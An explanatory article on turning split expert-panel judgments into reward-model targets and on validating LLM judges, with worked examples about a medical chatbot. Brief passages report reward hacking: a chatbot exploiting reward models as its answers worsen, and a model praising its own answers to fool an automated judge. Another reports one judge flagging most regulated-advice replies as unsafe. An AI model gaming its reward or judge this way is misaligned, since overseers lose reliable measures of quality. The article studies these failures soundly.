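The developer should compare pass/fail verdicts on the shared replies as well as average scores, because panels with the same average may fail different replies. Sixty random replies will contain few dangerous ones, so the developer can also send every reply that one panel flags to a second panel, mixed with unflagged replies to hide which were flagged.

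If the panels share the same description of a borderline reply, as in the American licensing tests, comparing them shows whether other physicians would apply this standard in the same way. To find out whether they would choose the same standard, the developer has to let each panel write its own description and set its own cut score before seeing anyone else's.

A panel's overall strictness matters less when a developer compares two models, because it cancels out if each panel grades both. The panels may still prefer different models. If two of the four panels favour the new model and two favour the old one, the developer should publish all four results, since the combined average could easily favour the other model with four new panels.

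## What should reward models and automated judges learn from a panel?

A developer can publish a split result as it is, but a reward model needs a target for every output or pair of outputs in its training data. When judges disagree, the developer has to decide what that target should be. The developer faces the same decision when an automated judge takes over most of a panel's grading.

### One split vote, three targets

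Suppose three physicians score two replies to the woman with the tight chest. Reply A opens by telling her to seek urgent care, and reply B opens by reassuring her.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Physician 2 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Physician 3 | 2 | 5 | B |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.67 | B |

A wins by majority vote, and a *soft label* records that two thirds of the physicians preferred A. Averaging the scores puts B ahead, because physician 3 favored B by more points than the other two combined favored A. That gap may reflect a stronger preference, but physician 3 may also just use more of the scale, in which case averaging gives that habit extra influence.

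A reward model that learns from average scores tries to predict 3.33 and 3.67. One that learns from comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If A's reward is higher than B's by a gap of *m*, the predicted chance that A wins is P = 1 / (1 + e^−m), and training reduces the loss

L = −[y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)]

The target *y* is 1 under majority vote and 2/3 with the soft label.

| Gap in reward (*m*) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss, majority vote | Loss, soft label |
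|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.35 |

With the majority label, a bigger gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, where the model predicts the two-thirds split. Entering the three votes as separate training examples has the same effect, because their average loss is the soft-label loss.

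A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so the effect of majority voting depends on whether the same people vote on every pair. Suppose two thirds of all physicians prefer replies like A, and the developer draws three physicians at random for each pair. The majority will favour A in 74% of pairs, so the model will somewhat overestimate support for A. But if the same three physicians grade every pair and always split two to one for A, with the same physician dissenting, the majority favours A every time and the dissenter has no influence.

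Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. Three judges will split 2 to 1 on 75% of pairs if physicians are evenly divided, and on 27% if nine in ten agree. A single 2-to-1 vote is therefore weak evidence of how divided the profession is, and the reward model has to learn the real split from many similar pairs.

Even an accurate soft label doesn't guarantee the minority a proportionate share of the trained chatbot's replies. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original was equally likely to give either reply, the chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty will give A e^(m/β) times as often as B, where m is the reward gap between them and β is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of ln 2, that is 2 to 1 when β is 1, but 1,024 to 1 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in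 *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe this amplification of the majority view as preference collapse. The soft label still matters when replies differ in other ways, because a clearer or kinder reply can make up for a small gap more easily than a large one.

### Should the panel's views become one reward?

The best argument for combining judgments is that the woman needs one reply, so somebody has to choose a policy. Combining also removes random error. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, a neural network learned the correct pattern despite random mistakes in the labels, and keeping each coder's mistakes as separate opinions would have achieved nothing.

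It therefore matters how much of the disagreement is error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators compared answers to general chatbot requests. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. From a hand-checked sample, they concluded that most disagreements came from taste or unclear requests. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. But they inferred these causes from the requests and answers, which can suggest why people might disagree but can't rule out that an annotator was careless.

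The main argument against combining judgments is that the result may match nobody's view. Jafari and colleagues argue that arithmetic can't resolve a difference between clinical philosophies. Suppose half of a panel prefers replies that disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and the other half prefers replies that don't. The soft label is 0.5 and the gap in reward is 0, so the reward model learns that disclosure doesn't matter, which no psychiatrist on the panel believes. Whether the trained chatbot discloses will then depend on incidental features of the replies, such as whether those with a disclaimer were also longer.

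### Ways to keep the disagreement

One alternative is to predict how judgments will spread out. A *Gaussian reward model* gives each output a mean reward *r* and a spread *s*, so that

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions the same. Their solution is to add two yes/no labels for each output, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good.

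Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of judges call a reply acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If only 69% call another reply acceptable but 50% still call it good, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. The second reply is more divisive, and a cautious developer could give it a lower reward by subtracting each reply's spread from its mean.

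If a few judges have each graded many outputs, and the records show who gave which score, a developer can instead train a model to predict each judge's scores. The developer can then estimate how a panel with two judges like psychiatrist C and one like A would score an output.

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models on data that doesn't record who cast each vote, so that the share of models preferring output A matches the share of people who prefer it. If people vote 2 to 1 for A, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of (1/3)², or 0.11, while three models that also split 2 to 1 have an error of zero. The models needn't correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same votes.

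A developer can train a separate chatbot on each of these reward models, then combine the chatbots' answers, pick one chatbot at random with probability proportional to its support, or let users choose. Letting users choose makes sense for writing style. For chest pain, picking at random would give a third of patients the reassuring reply because a third of physicians preferred it. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on sensitive questions.

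A developer can also decide openly whose judgment counts. If the developer requires the chatbot to say it is an AI, training labels should follow that rule rather than a vote on it. For a dangerous omission, the developer may decide that one physician's objection is enough. Keeping the original scores makes these choices easier to defend, because anyone can check how many judges the rule overrides.

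### Does modelling disagreement improve the trained model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to handle disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 chatbot responses on gender-related topics. They then trained seven language models on each version of the data with direct preference optimization.

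| Training data | Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | about three per response | −0.242 |
| Average rating | one per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | at most one per response | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | one per response | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | roughly 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as much training data, and it was hardly better than averaging. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because they used similar amounts of data. Averaging did better, and it keeps information about how toxic people found a response. Using only unanimous ratings did poorly, but that may just be because so little data was left. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, and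 its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

The choice of raters also had an effect, though a smaller one. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035.

The results for soft labels are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on several data sets and tested how often the models picked the better answer on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter model trained on two of the data sets.

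| Training data | Benchmark | Majority vote | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.3% | 60.9% |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference favoured majority voting. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses agreement between annotators as a sign of preference strength, also reports that soft labels are hard to use effectively.

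Fang and colleagues' method reached 78 to 82% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, but the extra labels came from an existing reward model or DeepSeek's language models, not from people. The improvement may therefore come from information about quality already in those models rather than from modelling disagreement. Training an ordinary reward model on the same labels would separate the two explanations.

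Soft labels had a clearer advantage when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. The three models (one with majority labels, one with soft labels and an ordinary Gaussian one) had been about equally good at picking the best of several answers. During training, the chatbot soon learned to exploit the majority-label and Gaussian models, getting high rewards as its answers got worse. Another reward model measured the decline, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

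Modelling disagreement is most reliably useful for finding contested outputs. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on HelpSteer2, an ordinary reward model separated two answers by almost as much when annotators had strong opposing preferences (1.34 points on average) as when they agreed (1.57). On MultiPref, a model that predicted a mean and a spread picked the preferred answer as often as an ordinary one did (66%), but was better at identifying which pairs people would disagree about. It scored 0.62 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while the ordinary model scored 0.46.

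A score of 0.62 is still low, so the model would miss many disputes. A developer could use it to choose which outputs to send to extra judges or to adjudication, and add a random sample to catch some of the disputes it misses. None of these experiments trained a model on judgments from a specialist panel that disagreed about a professional standard. The case for keeping each judge's scores from such a panel therefore depends more on being able to revisit a decision than on proof that the trained model will be better.

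### When an automated judge supplies the reward

Developers can also train a chatbot by having an automated judge check each output against an expert's rubric and using the weighted total as the reward, without fitting a reward model to human scores. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain that gaps in the rubric then affect training directly, and prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria.

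Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to praise its own answers, for example by saying that the following advice was the most relevant. This often fooled the automated judge, and experts would probably not have thought to forbid it in advance. The researchers therefore have a language model compare new answers with older ones during training and add criteria for the differences it finds. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. Because a language model chooses the new criteria, the experts who wrote the original rubric should review them.

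### Why matching the majority can mislead

Developers usually validate an automated judge by how often it matches the majority of a human panel. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that this is often the wrong test because it counts every mismatch equally. Suppose 90% of physicians call one reply unsafe and 60% call another unsafe. Judge X flags only the second reply, and judge Y flags only the first. The test scores them equally, even though X missed the reply that more physicians called unsafe.

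| | Matches the majority | Matches a randomly chosen physician |
|---|---|---|
| X misses the obvious case | 50% | (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35% |
| Y misses the borderline case | 50% | (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% |

Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing the automated judge with one person at a time and averaging the results. This suits tasks with no single correct answer, and tasks where missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. If there is a correct answer and all errors are equally bad, they recommend checking the judge against the truth itself, such as a biopsy result, because no panel can reliably replace it.

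An automated judge's agreement with a panel can overstate its accuracy, because people and automated judges can make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel's labels are wrong on 10% of outputs. A perfect automated judge would match 90% of the labels. A judge that repeated all of the panel's mistakes and was wrong on another 10% of outputs would also match 90%, but it would be right only 80% of the time. An automated judge trained on the panel's scores is particularly likely to repeat the panel's mistakes.

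Requiring judges to choose one label can also make the majority misleading. Suppose ten physicians have to label a reply "safe" or "unsafe". Four think only "safe" is defensible. The other six think both answers are reasonable, depending on how one reads the rubric, and choose "unsafe" to be cautious. The majority label is "unsafe", so an automated judge that answers "safe" is marked wrong, even though all ten physicians would accept its answer.

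*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that one person can consider more than one rating correct. The paper proves that forced choices can't reveal this indeterminacy unless raters have instructions for handling such cases. In the example, the vote would also be 6 to 4 if six physicians thought the reply was definitely unsafe.

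Across 11 rating tasks and eight language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating automated judges against forced-choice ratings can lead a developer to pick a judge up to 30% worse than the best one. On a toxicity task, this method ranked the best model seventh out of eight. They propose letting people select every rating they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions say to use it when both answers are defensible. The developer can then decide how to treat these cases. A safety filter might block them all, while a study of how often a chatbot is clearly dangerous might leave them out.

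### How close do automated judges come to experts?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting automated judges on essays, biology tasks and attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. It measured error as the average gap between the automated and the expert scores, rescaled so that the tasks were comparable. The simplest method, giving the automated judge the whole rubric in one prompt, worked best, reducing the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automated judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria gave worse results.

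In a small pilot, the best automated judge matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Experts supplied the reference scores, so the study can't show that an automated judge could replace them. Dev and colleagues advise checking an automated judge against specialists before using it.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. The grader has more room to improve than that gap suggests, because an automated judge could agree with an expert more often than a second expert does. If there are no ties and all pairs are equally hard, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time each pick the better work 82% of the time. An automated judge that always picked the better work would therefore agree with an expert 82% of the time. One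 that agrees 66% of the time picks the better work only about 75% of the time.

Automated judges can also disagree with each other much as psychiatrists do. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six automated judges grade a chatbot's responses for safety. Their verdicts were fairly close on questions about violence and other obvious harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out from the other five. It called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all. No human experts graded the responses, so the study can't show which verdicts were right. A developer who picks one of these judges is still choosing a policy on professional advice.

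### Severity and version changes

An automated judge can rank outputs sensibly and still be far too strict. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 automated judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so the judges were almost interchangeable by that measure. But on the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. If the scores were used to decide who passes, that difference would matter far more than the small differences in correlation.

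Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Severity differed in every pair, by up to 133 points, so a school that switched models could have seen its pupils' scores rise or fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. One model became unavailable partway through the study. Averaging repeated scores from the same model gave a more stable result but did not correct the model's severity.

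Regrading anchors works for automated judges as it does for people. Scoring 20 essays with both versions of a judge was enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. Adjusting each judge with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the removable error, though disagreement about particular essays remained. In the worst case, the adjustment cut the false-fail rate at a cut score from 56% to 10%.

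High agreement among automated judges can hide a faulty scale too. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same hate-speech questions that people had answered about social media comments. Each higher answer should require a more hateful comment. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha among the language models was 0.76, but the Rasch model's thresholds were out of order, so the language models weren't using the five answers as five increasing levels.

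These two studies involved grading essays and comments written by people, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbot replies. But a developer can run the same checks on them with a few dozen anchor outputs.

### Correcting an automated judge with a small panel

*Prediction-powered inference* combines an automated judge's speed with a panel's standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) traces it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues. An automated judge grades all the outputs, a panel grades a random subset, and the developer uses the gap between them on that subset to correct the overall result. In the form that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid recommend for companies in *EnterpriseVal*, the estimate is

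θ̂ = (1/N)·Σ f(y_i) − (1/n)·Σ [f(y_i) − h(y_i)]

The first sum covers all N outputs and the second covers the n outputs that the panel graded. For each output y_i, f is the automated judge's score and h is the panel's.

Suppose an automated judge grades 5,000 replies about chest symptoms and passes 82% of them. Physicians grade 200 of these, chosen at random.

| | Panel passes | Panel fails | Total |
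|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge passes | 132 | 30 | 162 (81%) |
| Automated judge fails | 6 | 32 | 38 (19%) |
| Total | 138 (69%) | 62 (31%) | 200 |

On the shared replies, the automated judge passes 12 percentage points more than the panel does. The corrected pass rate is therefore

0.82 − (0.81 − 0.69) = 0.70

Without the correction, the developer would have reported the wrong figure, 82%, and the large number of automated grades would have given it a margin of error of only about one point.

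For pass/fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate. When the 200 replies are a small part of the total, it is approximately

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/N + (d − g²)/n

Here *p* is the automated judge's pass rate, *d* is the share of replies on which it and the panel disagree, and *g* is the gap between their pass rates. In the example, *d* is 0.18 and *g* is 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Physicians would have to grade about 245 replies to get the same precision without an automated judge, so the 5,000 automated grades have saved them only 45 replies' worth of grading.

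A more accurate automated judge would save many more expert grades. If it disagreed with the panel on 4% of replies and the gap was 2 points, the same 200 expert grades would give an estimate as precise as about 880 would alone. On a five-point scale, an automated judge that always scored exactly half a point too high would be ideal, because subtracting the gap would remove the whole error. This correction for severity is easy, but the estimate remains uncertain when the judge's errors vary from reply to reply.

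A refinement called PPI++ gives the automated judge less weight when it is less informative. It starts from the panel's result and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the automated judge's averages on all the replies and on the subset:

θ̂ = 0.69 + λ·(0.82 − 0.81)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 ignores the automated judge. The best λ in the example is about 0.6, which makes the 200 expert grades as informative as about 285 would be on their own. The method can perform poorly with very few expert grades, so the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* does not report a result with fewer than 15.

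The subset must be random. If physicians grade only the replies that look doubtful, the gap will apply to those replies and not to the thousands of others. Each chatbot also needs its own expert grades, because an automated judge may grade one more leniently than another. This is especially important if a chatbot was trained to score well with the same judge, since it may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

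Prediction-powered inference removes bias only relative to the panel. The 70% is an estimate of the share of the 5,000 replies that these physicians would pass. If they all overlook the same warning sign, the corrected figure includes their mistake, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect it. If a second panel would pass only 60%, the interval doesn't cover that difference, because it accounts only for which replies were sampled. Adding more automated grades can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of panel.
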